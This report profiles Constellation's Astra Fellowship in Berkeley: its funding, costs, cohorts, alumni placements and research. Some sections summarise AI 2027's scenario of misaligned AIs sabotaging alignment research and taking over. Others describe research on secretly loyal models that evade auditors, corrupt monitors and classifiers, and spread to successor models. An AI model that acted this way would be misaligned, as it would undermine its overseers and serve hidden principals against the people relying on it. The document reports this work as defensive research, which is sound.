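# The Astra Fellowship at Constellation in Berkeley

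## What the fellowship is, who runs it and who pays for it

The Astra Fellowship is a funded, in-person research program in Berkeley, California, for people who want careers in AI safety. The field includes technical research and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Constellation, a Berkeley nonprofit that runs a shared research center for the field, announced the program in October 2023. Each fellow spends three to six months on a project, guided by a mentor who is a senior researcher in the same area. Two cohorts have finished and a third is under way.

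### What a fellow does

The work is full-time, and fellows in the current cohort belong to one of two streams. Those in the empirical stream run machine learning experiments on subjects including alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend), control (limiting the damage a system could do if its goals were bad), tests of what models can do, and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check). Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* says that host organizations pitch projects to fellows at the start, and each fellow then chooses one with a mentor. Fellows in the strategy and governance stream research policy, institutions and which AI risks deserve attention. Most work within their mentor's priorities, though Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* says that a small number can pursue a topic alone.

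Mentors mostly work outside Constellation, at research groups, think tanks, grantmakers or AI companies. They meet their fellows every week and bring knowledge of which questions are open, what others have tried and whether a result is convincing. Fellows also have a separate weekly meeting with a research manager, a Constellation employee whose job is to keep the project on course. The managers have varied backgrounds. One spent seven years at Tesla, another led engineering teams at software startups, and a third studied medicine and worked as a global health researcher. Some have also done AI policy research, but the mix of backgrounds suggests that the job is closer to project management than to scientific supervision.

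Constellation expects many fellows to join the groups that take part in the program, according to its *Astra Fellowship* page, and offers to connect others with employers in its network. Fellows who would rather start an organization can get help with hiring, fundraising and business operations. The natural measure of success for such a program is the number of AI safety jobs that fellows would not have got, or would have got later, without it. That number is much harder to establish than the number of fellows with jobs, because people who win a place on a selective program might well have found work anyway. They also have alternatives such as MATS, an older program based in Berkeley that offers mentored AI safety research and shares some mentors with Astra.

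The program began with a forum post, *Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program and Astra Fellowship* (AF, billz and colleagues, 2023), which invited applications on October 26, 2023, with a deadline about two weeks later. The post offered around 20 places on Astra, whose fellows would work with mentors, whom Constellation then called "advisors", and around 20 more on a separate program for researchers who wanted to continue their own work from the Berkeley office. The second call came almost two years later, when USC Viterbi's *[PhD] Berkeley Constellation Astra Fellowship Opportunity* (2025) passed on Constellation's notice to doctoral students. The exact dates for the third cohort come from Granted AI, a site that republishes funding notices.

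| Cohort | Applications closed | Program dates |
|---|---|---|
| First | November 10, 2023 | January 8 to April 1, 2024 |
| Second ("Spring 2026") | September 26, 2025 | January 5 to March 31, 2026, with an extension to the end of June |
| Third ("Fall 2026") | May 3, 2026 | September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027 |

### Constellation and its origin in Redwood Research

Constellation's main asset is its research center in downtown Berkeley. The center takes up 60,000 square feet, and about 250 people work there each day, according to Constellation's *Director of Business Operations* (2026), a job ad from April. Many of them work for other organizations that use the space. A fellow therefore eats lunch and attends seminars with people from much of the field, including possible future employers. Constellation expects fellows to gain more from five months there than they would from doing the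 same work elsewhere. That is plausible, and several former participants have said something similar, but Constellation offers no comparison with people who did the same work elsewhere.

Astra is one of several programs that share the building. The others listed in Constellation's *Programs* include a visiting fellowship for people who already work full-time in AI safety, an incubator that gives new organizations four months of funding and support, and a three-month residency for generalists. Constellation's research managers also support fellowships run with Anthropic and OpenAI.

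Constellation grew out of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group in Berkeley that Nate Thomas cofounded and led for two years. It was still a Redwood project in June 2023, according to *Constellation — Coworking Space* by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and people from roughly 20 organizations used the office. Some Open Philanthropy staff also worked there. By then Constellation had helped run two training programs, the ML for Alignment Bootcamp and a month-long Redwood program on the internal workings of AI models. When it advertised Astra that autumn, it said more than 15 participants from its earlier programs had jobs in AI safety.

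Constellation legally separated from Redwood in 2023, when a nonprofit called Constellation Research Center was formed. Redwood transferred $4,341,360 to it, along with other assets belonging to the project. Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center*, a page on a site that summarizes nonprofits' tax filings, describes the money as a grant that Redwood had held for Constellation's use. The nonprofit received its tax-exempt ruling in January 2024, the month the first fellows arrived. Cause IQ classes it as a subordinate of Redwood Research Group, while Constellation describes its parent body as an independent nonprofit.

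Constellation and Redwood Research remain close, whatever their legal relationship. Nate Thomas was for a time both chair of Redwood's board and chief executive of Constellation, according to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*. He has since stepped down as chief executive, and The Org's *Nate Thomas* lists him as "former CEO". He was still on Constellation's board in April 2026. Another board member, Owain Evans, who runs the research group Truthful AI, is an Astra mentor, as are several people who work at Redwood.

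By April 2026 the nonprofit was hiring under a new name, Constellation Institute. The tax number in Holdings' *Constellation Institute Inc* matches the one on the old entity's record, so this is the same organization. The research center is now formally one of the institute's projects.

An early, undated job ad from Constellation described a team of seven full-time employees under a president, Bill Zito. By April 2026, Constellation had about 30 staff, planned to have 40 to 50 within a year, and had Meghna Mann as president. Mann no longer appears on the staff page, which now lists Nicole Ross as interim CEO. Ross previously led Constellation's events and convening work, and before that worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Under Ross, Connor Smith and Peter Wallich jointly lead the research programs team and are responsible for the fellowships.

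### The money

Most of the money with a known source comes from Coefficient Giving, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. The foundation was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its first grant to Constellation, in June 2023, was $3.0 million for the Berkeley office. In January 2024 it recommended $617,000 to support the Astra fellows and sent the money through a separate nonprofit, AI Safety Support. In April it gave Constellation $3.2 million in general support.

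Two much larger grants, together worth $16.75 million, followed. Good Ventures' *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses* dates them to June 2024. They pay for programs and related operating costs. Open Philanthropy listed research, alignment workshops, residencies and fellowships among the uses but gave no figure for any of them. All these grants total about $23.6 million, and only the $617,000 grant has Astra's name on it.

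Constellation grew quickly. In 2023, its first year and a partial one, it had revenue of $5,958,891, expenses of $2,812,000 and 13 employees, according to tax figures on Cause IQ. Redwood's transfer made up nearly three quarters of that revenue. Another $1.06 million came from program services, probably largely fees from organizations that used the office.

The 2024 revenue figure is less certain. Lucido Data's *Constellation Research Center Inc* puts it at $12.6 million and Holdings at $13.1 million. Holdings gives no year, but both sites list assets of $18.3 million, so they are very likely describing the same filing. Lucido Data also lists zero expenses for 2024, which cannot be right for an organization with staff and a large office, and is a reason not to rely on its exact figures. Both revenue figures are well below the $19.95 million that Open Philanthropy awarded Constellation directly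 that year, so roughly $7 million of the award must have reached the accounts later.

Constellation gives no reason for the 21-month gap between the first and second cohorts on its program page or in its 2026 recruiting post for the third cohort. A shortage of money seems unlikely, since the June 2024 grants covered fellowship programs and arrived about two months after the first fellows finished. Constellation was small and had just become independent, so it may not have had the staff to run Astra again soon, but that is a guess.

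The best figure for Constellation's 2026 budget is about $20 million a year, from its own April job ad, which names no funder other than Coefficient Giving. Constellation also accepts public donations through a page titled *Constellation Institute, Inc*, but the page doesn't show how much they bring in. Depending on a single foundation gives the fellowship steady funding for as long as that foundation approves of it. The main funder also has an unusually close view of the program because some of its employees mentor Astra fellows.

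### What one fellow costs

The $617,000 works out to about $31,000 for each fellow in the first cohort if Constellation filled the 20 or so places it announced. The total is probably accurate, because Open Philanthropy updated it in July 2024, after the cohort had finished.

In 2024 Constellation paid fellows a stipend and covered their housing and travel, and Open Philanthropy did not specify which of these its grant was for. Over a program of less than three months, $31,000 comes to around $11,000 a month, which is more than the stipend Constellation pays now, so the grant may have paid for some of the housing too.

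Constellation's program page for the second cohort lists a stipend of $8,400 a month, plus about $15,000 a month for each empirical fellow to spend on computing, the rented processor time needed to train and test AI models. The third cohort's terms are much the same. Every fellow receives $8,400 a month, or $42,000 over five months, a rate of about $100,000 a year. Each empirical fellow also gets up to $15,000 a month for computing. Over five months that could reach $75,000 and bring the total to $117,000, though a fellow whose experiments are small may spend far less. Strategy fellows, who don't need computing, get $2,000 for travel to workshops and conferences, for a total of $44,000.

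These sums exclude the office, the meals, Constellation's staff and the mentors' time. Constellation's 2025 job ad, *Research Program Manager*, lists a salary of $130,000 to $200,000 a year for the people who do the weekly check-ins. If one manager looked after ten fellows (a number chosen only for illustration), five months of that salary would add $5,400 to $8,300 per fellow.

A cruder estimate, which includes the building, divides Constellation's $20 million budget among the 250 people who work there daily. That comes to $80,000 a year each, or about $33,000 for five months. This overstates the overhead, because the budget presumably also covers stipends and events, but a strategy fellow still probably costs well over $44,000.

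The cohorts are harder to compare because Constellation paid for housing in 2024, but the published benefits for the third cohort do not include it. Those fellows presumably pay Berkeley rents out of their $8,400 a month.

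## The first cohort, 2024: AI 2027 and the jobs fellows took

Constellation's first mentors included Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Ethan Perez and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, Daniel Kokotajlo and Richard Ngo of OpenAI, and Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Owain Evans, who studied self-knowledge in language models, and Rob Long, a philosopher who offered projects on AI ethics, were also mentors. The program was planned for about 20 fellows in early 2024, with some flexibility on dates. Constellation probably extended the application deadline by a week to November 17, since copies of the call on two forums give deadlines a week apart.

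### Astra or MATS

MATS was also running a program that winter. Commenting on the call for applications by AF and colleagues, Jay Bailey asked how applicants should choose between Astra and MATS. Alexandra Bates, who co-wrote the call, thought the main differences were the mentors and the chance to talk to researchers in the Constellation office.

Ryan Kidd, who was co-director of MATS, gave the longest answer. He listed MATS's strengths as a cohort of 50 to 60 people, a four-month extension, training for future research leads and an alumni network that had already produced several organizations. But he called Astra the "obviously better choice" for anyone mainly interested in AI governance, AI ethics, big-picture questions like those Cotra and Davidson studied, or working with ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities. That recommendation is fairly credible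 because it came from the co-director of a rival program. Shlegeris, Perez, Hubinger and Evans were mentoring in both programs, so someone Astra turned down could still end up working with the same mentor.

On LessWrong, another forum, a user called Chipmonk complained that the range of research areas was narrower than expected. Another commenter explained that most of the mentors seemed to work on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), work on tests and demonstrations of dangerous behavior, or think about alignment much as the researcher Paul Christiano does. Nobody on the list worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for something to have goals and make decisions. Chipmonk agreed and wanted agent foundations most.

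Constellation replied in the thread under the post by AF and colleagues that it might add a few mentors and that some had chosen not to appear on the website. The commenter who had spelled out the complaint only partly agreed with it, and pointed out that very few people work on agent foundations and that they may not have been free to mentor. The complaint seems fair for the technical mentors but less so for the whole list, which included Kokotajlo for forecasting and Long for ethics. The cohort's best-known work came out of the forecasting.

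### How a fellowship project became *AI 2027*

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student, worked with Kokotajlo. They write in a testimonial for Constellation that they first did so through Astra and that the scenario they started there "eventually became AI 2027". This fits with AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which puts the start of the first draft in January 2024, the month the program began. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls writing most of that draft with some help from Kokotajlo. Dean stayed for six months and made forecasts about the AI chip industry, government intervention and international coordination, according to IAPS's *Romeo Dean*, a profile from a think tank where Dean was later a fellow.

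Most of the work came after the fellowship. Thomas Larsen joined in mid-2024 and worked on the scenario full-time with Lifland and Kokotajlo, while Dean worked part-time on forecasts of computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, and Lifland credits his rewriting with a large part of the scenario's success. The group once threw out a complete version and started again. They published the scenario on April 3, 2025, about 15 months after the first draft.

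Lifland, Dean and Kokotajlo also co-founded the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that produced the scenario. Astra can fairly be credited with starting the collaboration, but less so with bringing Lifland into the field, since Lifland was already publishing AI forecasts in 2022.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 onward. By early 2026, progress in AI software is 1.5 times as fast with help from AI systems as it would be with people working alone. In early 2027, AI systems come close to automating all coding, and China steals OpenBrain's best model. Each generation of AI then helps build the next, leading by December 2027 to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Meanwhile, OpenBrain's staff find signs that the AIs are sabotaging alignment research,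 someone leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

The scenario has two endings. In the "race" ending, which the group thought more likely, OpenBrain continues development. The AIs have goals of their own and build successors with the same goals, while people hand over more and more decisions. Robots build factories that build more robots. The United States and China agree to merge their AIs into one system, unaware that both are misaligned, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain takes a few months to switch to a safer design, and its AIs turn out to be aligned. Lifland told AXRP that the good ending depends on luck. The group tried for some time to write an ending in which people had enough time to be sure of their AIs, but couldn't make the international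 politics believable.

Lifland doesn't think the details are likely. He gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AIs acquire in the story, and he puts the chance that misaligned AIs would kill all humans at under 50%.

### The reception and the revised dates

*AI 2027* got far more attention than Lifland had expected, most of it positive, including from readers who disagreed with it. He was disappointed that few people wrote good alternative scenarios, for which the group had planned to offer thousands of dollars in prizes. Two critics, Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal, found faults in the model behind the dates, and the group corrected some of these faults. Lifland thought titotal was too dismissive of such forecasting in general.

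The year in the title was the group's single most likely year, though many readers took it as a firm prediction. The group's medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance, were later. When they published a new model at the end of 2025, newspapers including the *Guardian* reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. AI Futures Project objected that these articles had compared the old most likely year with new figures of a different kind. The group's forecast had moved later, but by less than reported.

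The table shows each forecaster's median date for AI that can match or beat the best human specialists at nearly all mental work. For April 2026, it applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft begun) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
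| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The April change followed unexpectedly fast progress in AI coding. In August 2026 the dates moved slightly earlier again, and AI Futures Project said they assume development as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. By late November, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel, who hosted the debate, adds that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, which would be the scenario's original date.

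The group also grades its own predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026 the estimate was 70% to 90%. The group judged that the chapter on coding automation in early 2026 had held up well, but China had not consolidated its AI projects by the middle of the year, as the scenario had predicted it would.

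Since then the group has moved into policy. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments delay superintelligence until 2040, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. That is a lot of influence for a project that began in a three-month fellowship, and no other known project from the cohort has had nearly as much.

### Other fellows, from project to job

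Several fellows went to work for the people who had mentored them. Aryan Bhatt worked with Shlegeris during the program, took a job at Redwood Research and now runs a team there. Michael Chen worked with METR as a fellow, joined its policy team straight afterwards and told Constellation that Astra "directly led" to the job. Both employers had months to watch the fellow work before making an offer.

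For other fellows, the link between Astra and their later jobs is less direct. Martin Soto, now at the UK AI Security Institute, values the conversations at Constellation but does not credit Astra with the job. Felix Binder, who came from cognitive science and is a research scientist at Meta, told Constellation that without its community and Astra, "I likely would not be where I am today". Henry Sleight was a fellow under Perez, then built up MATS's London program, and now works on special projects at Constellation. Constellation chose these success stories for its website, so they are weak evidence of how the typical fellow fared.

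### Can a language model report on itself?

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) examines whether language models can introspect, that is, know things about themselves that they could not have worked out from their training data. Binder did the work as an Astra fellow, according to the paper's acknowledgments. Evans supervised the project, Perez and Long were co-authors, and Sleight helped with research management.

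The team gave models short tasks, such as continuing a series of numbers or completing a sentence. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model to predict some property of its answer, such as whether the number would be even or what the second character would be. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. Models did badly at this without training, so the team trained each one on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and then tested it on kinds of task it had not seen in training.

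A model could pass that test by learning patterns in the examples, without introspecting. The team therefore trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If introspection played no part, the second model should have predicted the first about as well as the first predicted itself, but it did worse. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. With more data, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at 35.2%, still below Llama's 48.5% on itself.

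In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on a different model's answers to change its behavior, but gave it no new examples of self-prediction. GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time, which suggests it was not just repeating memorized facts about itself.

The ability was narrow. Models could not predict features of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama scored 74.5% when predicting itself, and GPT-4o scored 76.5% when predicting Llama. The training also did not improve most other kinds of self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues acknowledged that the tasks had no practical use, because anyone who wants to know a model's answer can run the model.

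Later work has left the question open. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reported a negative result and pointed out that a model may predict itself better than another model does because the two differ in training or built-in tendencies, without any introspection. Binder's team had tested pairs of models in both directions, which rules out a simple gap in ability but not these other differences. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic argued for a form of introspection in newer models. By November, the studies cited in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) included one that found models can recognize noise added to their internal activity, and another titled "Can LLMs introspect? A reality check". The Astra paper was early work in a now busy area, and its results apply to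 models that are long out of date.

### What "over 80%" means

Constellation's main evidence about the first cohort as a whole is a statement on its program page that "over 80%" now work full-time in AI safety, at organizations including Redwood, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the American and British government institutes that test AI. Constellation does not say there how many fellows it counted, who they are, when it counted them or what it considers an AI safety job.

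The figure was circulating by September 2025, when Opportunities for Youth (2025), a site that lists openings, carried Constellation's pitch for the second cohort. The program had ended almost a year and a half earlier, long enough for people to find work in many ways. Constellation still used the word "now" in its 2026 call for the third cohort. An April 2026 forum post, also advertising the program for Constellation, says instead that 80% "landed" full-time roles after Astra. A fellow who took a safety job and left it a year later would count only under the forum post's wording.

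If there were 20 fellows, "over 80%" means at least 17, and each doubtful case changes the result by five percentage points. Two of the seven fellows named above are doubtful cases. Binder's title at Meta doesn't show whether the work is on safety, and Sleight works at the organization that ran the fellowship. Counting both would be reasonable, but so would a stricter rule. MATS's evaluation of its program from the same winter at least gives the basic numbers, 63 participants and 20 mentors.

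Critics have a more basic objection to fellows taking jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, one they have also made against MATS. They say programs like these supply staff to the companies building the most advanced AI. Defenders reply that safety teams at those companies do useful work, some of which requires access to the newest models. They also argue that such programs can shift the balance of the field toward safety. If 10,000 people worked on making AI more capable and 1,000 on making it safe, a program that sent 500 people to each side would change the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. This argument holds only if the balance between the two groups matters more than the speed of AI development, which critics dispute.

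Astra should be judged by the number of jobs that fellows would not have gotten without it. The 80% figure would not measure this even if it were perfectly documented, because Constellation picked people who already looked likely to succeed in AI safety, and some had a head start.

The best way to measure Astra's effect would be to compare fellows with applicants who only just missed a place. Ideally Constellation would pick at random among the candidates it found hardest to separate, then follow both groups for two years and apply the same definition of a safety job to each. Some of those who missed out would join other programs, so the comparison would help show what Astra adds to the alternatives, which is what a funder needs to know.

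To take an invented example, if 17 of 20 fellows had safety jobs after two years, and so did 12 of 20 people who had narrowly missed a place, Astra would have added about five jobs. Counting only the $617,000 grant for the cohort, that is roughly $123,000 per added job, compared with $36,000 if Astra were credited with all 17. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about minus 2 to plus 52 percentage points, so Constellation would need to combine several cohorts to get a more precise estimate.

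An easier but weaker method is to ask people what they would have done otherwise. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told Constellation that without its visiting fellowship, which is separate from Astra, Mallen probably wouldn't have got the Redwood job, or at least not within a year. Constellation could ask every Astra fellow the same question, including those who never found a job in the field.

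## The second cohort, early 2026: the research its fellows produced

Constellation opened applications for the second cohort on August 28, 2025, with projects in five areas: empirical research, technical policy and governance, strategy and conceptual research, AI security, and building the AI safety field. It was looking for people with relevant expertise who wanted to work full-time in AI safety or start an organization. Applicants didn't need AI safety experience, and Constellation said many of its most effective fellows had come from neighboring fields.

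Applications were open for about four weeks. The official deadline was September 26, but Evans told people who wanted to join the Truthful AI team that they could apply until October 10, so Constellation probably extended it, as it seems to have done in 2023. According to Constellation's timetable, acceptances went out on November 6, two months before the January 5 start. The basic program ended on March 31, after 12 weeks, about as long as in 2024, but the optional extension to the end of June roughly doubled the time a fellow could spend on a project.

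### Who the fellows were

Constellation's program page does not give the size of the second cohort, the number of applicants or the jobs fellows took afterwards, and it now lists the third cohort's mentors. The second cohort included Joe Kwon, Harry Mayne, Dewi Gould, Yong Zheng-Xin and Andy Wang. Mayne worked with Evans, and Gould was at Redwood Research. Mayne, Yong and Wang gave Constellation promotional testimonials for its site.

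Gould has roughly the background Constellation was asking for, with an Oxford doctorate in mathematical physics and a thesis on string theory. Gould then worked at the Alan Turing Institute, generating synthetic scenarios for automated air-traffic control. But Gould had already done some AI research, co-writing a paper for the Reinforcement Learning Conference in 2025.

Mentors also use the fellowship to recruit. Evans recommended Astra as a good way to join Truthful AI and expected to hire some fellows full-time. Two people Evans mentored in 2024, James Chua and Jan Betley, already worked there.

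### Testing Kimi K2.5

Some fellows worked on an independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model in January 2026, so the evaluation must come from the second cohort. Constellation cites the evaluation and research on capabilities elicitation (finding out the most a model can do) as examples of what earlier fellows have released, but doesn't name the fellows who worked on the evaluation.

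Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and train it further. A company that offers a model only through its own service can watch for misuse, add filters and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. Moonshot can't recall downloaded copies, and people who have them can remove the safeguards by retraining the model. Moonshot also released Kimi K2.5 without a safety report, leaving outsiders to publish one.

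This kind of project suits a short fellowship. The model already exists, the team can reuse many of other researchers' tests, and the results are immediately useful to anyone deciding whether to build on the model. The results also go out of date quickly, since a developer may replace a model within months.

### Joe Kwon and secretly loyal AIs

Kwon worked on a less immediate danger, models with secret loyalties. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) defines these as models that someone has intentionally caused to advance the interests of a particular beneficiary, called the principal, without disclosing this to the people who run, audit or use them. The principal could be a government, a company, an executive at an AI company or anyone else with the means and motive.

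Such loyalties can be narrow or broad both in when they are active and in what the model does. A loyalty might be active only after a particular password or signal, or all the time, with the model looking for a chance to help in every conversation. The model might take a single action fixed in advance, such as inserting a certain flaw into code, or do whatever it thinks would help most. A model that is broad in both ways would be like a capable spy. It is an open question whether anyone could build one with current methods.

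The main worry is that secretly loyal AIs would help a few people take power. Someone trying to seize control of a country normally needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and many may refuse. If AI systems did more of that work and secretly answered to one person, fewer people would be able to refuse. Formation Research, a startup founded by Kwon's co-author Alfie Lamerton, explains in *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* that it has concentrated on the problem for this reason. A foreign government could also benefit. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* considers a state that subverts a widely used American model and gains geopolitical leverage while the United States remains largely unaware.

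*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes how a secret loyalty could also spread from one model to others. In its scenario, AI takes over nearly all of a company's AI development. A secretly loyal model then tampers with that work so that its successors have the same loyalty, and eventually every system the company makes has it. The attacker would need to corrupt only one model, early enough. According to the post, such attacks could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research.

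#### How strong the evidence is

The best evidence that secret loyalties are possible comes from an experiment by Lamerton and Fabien Roger, another co-author of the agenda. They trained versions of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model, to favor a principal under specific conditions. Auditors who had realistic information and access, and could only talk to the models, could not tell them from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form.

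Kwon and colleagues also point to Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users found that it looked up Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and resulted from the model identifying its maker. If so, it was not a secret loyalty under the agenda's definition, which requires intent. The case still shows that a widely used model can favor one person's views without its users being told.

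Other researchers have separately demonstrated several steps that a more ambitious attack would need. They have shown that an attacker can plant corrupted data on the web at modest cost, and that some hidden behaviors survive safety training. The agenda also cites then-unpublished work by Clarke and colleagues, which found that mixing corrupted data with clean data can strengthen certain hidden behaviors.

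The experiments support the narrow version of the threat, but the argument about seizing power depends mostly on the broad version. The research is still worth doing now because defenses also take time to develop. The full paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues for more research, and the evidence supports that better than it would support a prediction of catastrophe.

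#### Why current defenses may fail

The agenda identifies weaknesses in four kinds of defense, including data inspection and behavioral tests. Some traits pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless, and an attacker might spread the corruption over several stages of training so that each stage looks harmless by itself. Tests would have to cover many possible principals, and models can sometimes tell that they are being tested.

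Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it gives one person or company special weight in its decisions. This is difficult because a model contains a lot of information about famous people without being loyal to them, and a loyalty triggered by a password may leave little trace. Monitoring a model during use could at least limit it to subtle, low-stakes actions, but an attacker who can interfere with the model's training might also corrupt the monitor. In one study that Kwon and colleagues cite, 32 corrupted examples were enough to plant a hidden weakness in a safety classifier, a model that screens for harmful content.

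A secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary, which gives defenders one advantage. They can give a model pairs of requests that differ only in who would gain, such as the same contract review for two rival companies, and look for consistent favoritism. This kind of test is harder to design for a model that has developed bad goals by accident, since nobody knows in advance what those goals are. The test would still miss a loyalty to a beneficiary the testers hadn't thought of, or one that stayed inactive without its password.

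#### What the agenda proposes

Kwon and colleagues recommend building models with known loyalties, from narrow to broad, as test cases. Researchers could then measure how well existing methods detect these loyalties and whether the methods can remove a loyalty when its trigger is unknown. The agenda also calls for research on which attacks are practical and how secure the monitors are. Forethought's short summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, describes the work on monitors as finding out whether hidden behaviors survive the training used to build safety classifiers.

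The agenda recommends that AI companies strictly control access to training, even for executives, who could have both a motive and the authority to get around ordinary checks. It also advises governments to buy AI from several companies and to get their testing tools from someone other than the company they are testing.

This research could teach people how to make secretly loyal models. One co-author, replying to a reader and speaking only for themselves, agreed that the risk was real and suggested publishing studies of the test models without explaining how to make them. This is sensible, but it conflicts with the agenda's goal of reproducible test models. Other teams can't reproduce a model from a paper that leaves out the method, so they would have to rely on the original team to share it.

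Another reader asked whether anyone could "brainwash" an AI into changing its loyalty. The reply was that this is probably possible in the near term, but the threat depends on developers being fairly good at giving models the goals they choose. If they aren't, a would-be dictator might end up with an AI that serves nobody, which is the more familiar problem of misalignment.

### How much of this was due to Astra?

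Kwon published a first post on secret loyalties on February 12, about five weeks after the program began, and four more between February 23 and 26. They covered how these loyalties differ from ordinary hidden behaviors, several ways an attacker might install them, and how effective monitoring would be. The joint agenda followed on May 13, six weeks after the basic program ended, so the extension probably helped.

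The agenda has ten authors, including Evans, Daniel Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson, who were all mentors in the first cohort. Kwon says feedback from people at Astra with "strong conceptual clarity" helped him write it. A researcher working alone would have struggled to get detailed comments from so many of these people in four months, so this is the clearest example of the Berkeley office being useful.

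Kwon might well have produced something similar without Astra, though perhaps more slowly or with fewer co-authors. He had already done threat modeling with Forethought and worked on AI governance at GovAI, according to MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, and had written a 2022 paper on AI forecasting with Evans and others.

Apart Research, which organizes short research events, held a Secret Loyalties Hackathon from July 24 to 26. The paper inspired the event, according to a participant's account, *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*. Kwon now works on safety standards at Guidelight AI Standards. He and Lamerton also mentor a stream at MATS, the main alternative to Astra, in which participants build secretly loyal test models and try to detect them.

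### Can a model's explanations help predict its behavior?

Mayne and Gould wrote *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* with four co-authors. The paper is about the explanations that language models give for their own answers. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer, and researchers worry that models often give plausible reasons that had little to do with it. The paper concludes, as its subtitle states, that a model's explanations do help predict what it will do.

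This is close to the subject of *Looking Inward*, the first-cohort paper in which Binder and colleagues asked whether a model could predict its own answers. Mayne and Gould's paper is about whether a model's explanations are useful for prediction. An explanation could be useful in this way without being a complete account of the model's reasoning, just as a person's stated reasons can be incomplete and still help predict their next decision.

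The paper is weak evidence of what Astra contributed, because much of the work probably came before the program. Gould started as a fellow on January 1, and ICML accepted the paper by May 1. The conference usually closes submissions around the end of January, which would have left less than a month to design, run and write up the study. Gould also doesn't describe it as a fellowship project on the personal site. The paper is better evidence that Constellation chose people who could already produce research at this level.

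Experiments can be harder to fit into a short fellowship than evaluations or agendas because they often need several attempts before they give a clear result. A team can publish an evaluation as soon as it is ready, and Kwon could post his ideas week by week and revise them after criticism. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, usually takes submissions in May, so fellows in the January cohort who left on March 31 would have had to finish their papers after their funding ended.

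## The third cohort, from September 2026: selection, mentors and ties to AI companies

The third cohort runs for five months, so its fellows don't need an extension to finish a substantial project. Constellation replaced the second cohort's five subject areas with two streams, one empirical and one on strategy and governance, each with its own mentors and selection process.

Constellation's program page is unreliable for the cohort's dates. In late November, it listed the current mentors and a five-month program but gave the previous cohort's timetable, with a January 5 start and an extension ending on "Jun 31". A copy that Granted AI made in the spring listed the September start but put acceptances on November 6, almost eight weeks after the program began. The calls for the two streams both give the dates as September 2026 to February 2027.

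### How Constellation chose the fellows

Applicants to the empirical stream sent a resume and the names of at least two referees. Constellation screened these applications, then set a coding test and checked references. Those who passed did work tests (sample tasks similar to the job) and then had an interview. The coding test seems to have run on CodeSignal, a commercial testing platform. In the comments on bruce's forum post advertising the program for Constellation, one applicant asked whether anyone had heard back after the "codesignal round".

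Constellation wanted empirical fellows with strong Python skills, basic knowledge of machine learning and AI safety, and the initiative to resolve an ambiguous problem on their own. Some mentors also wanted advanced knowledge and a good sense of which research questions are worth pursuing.

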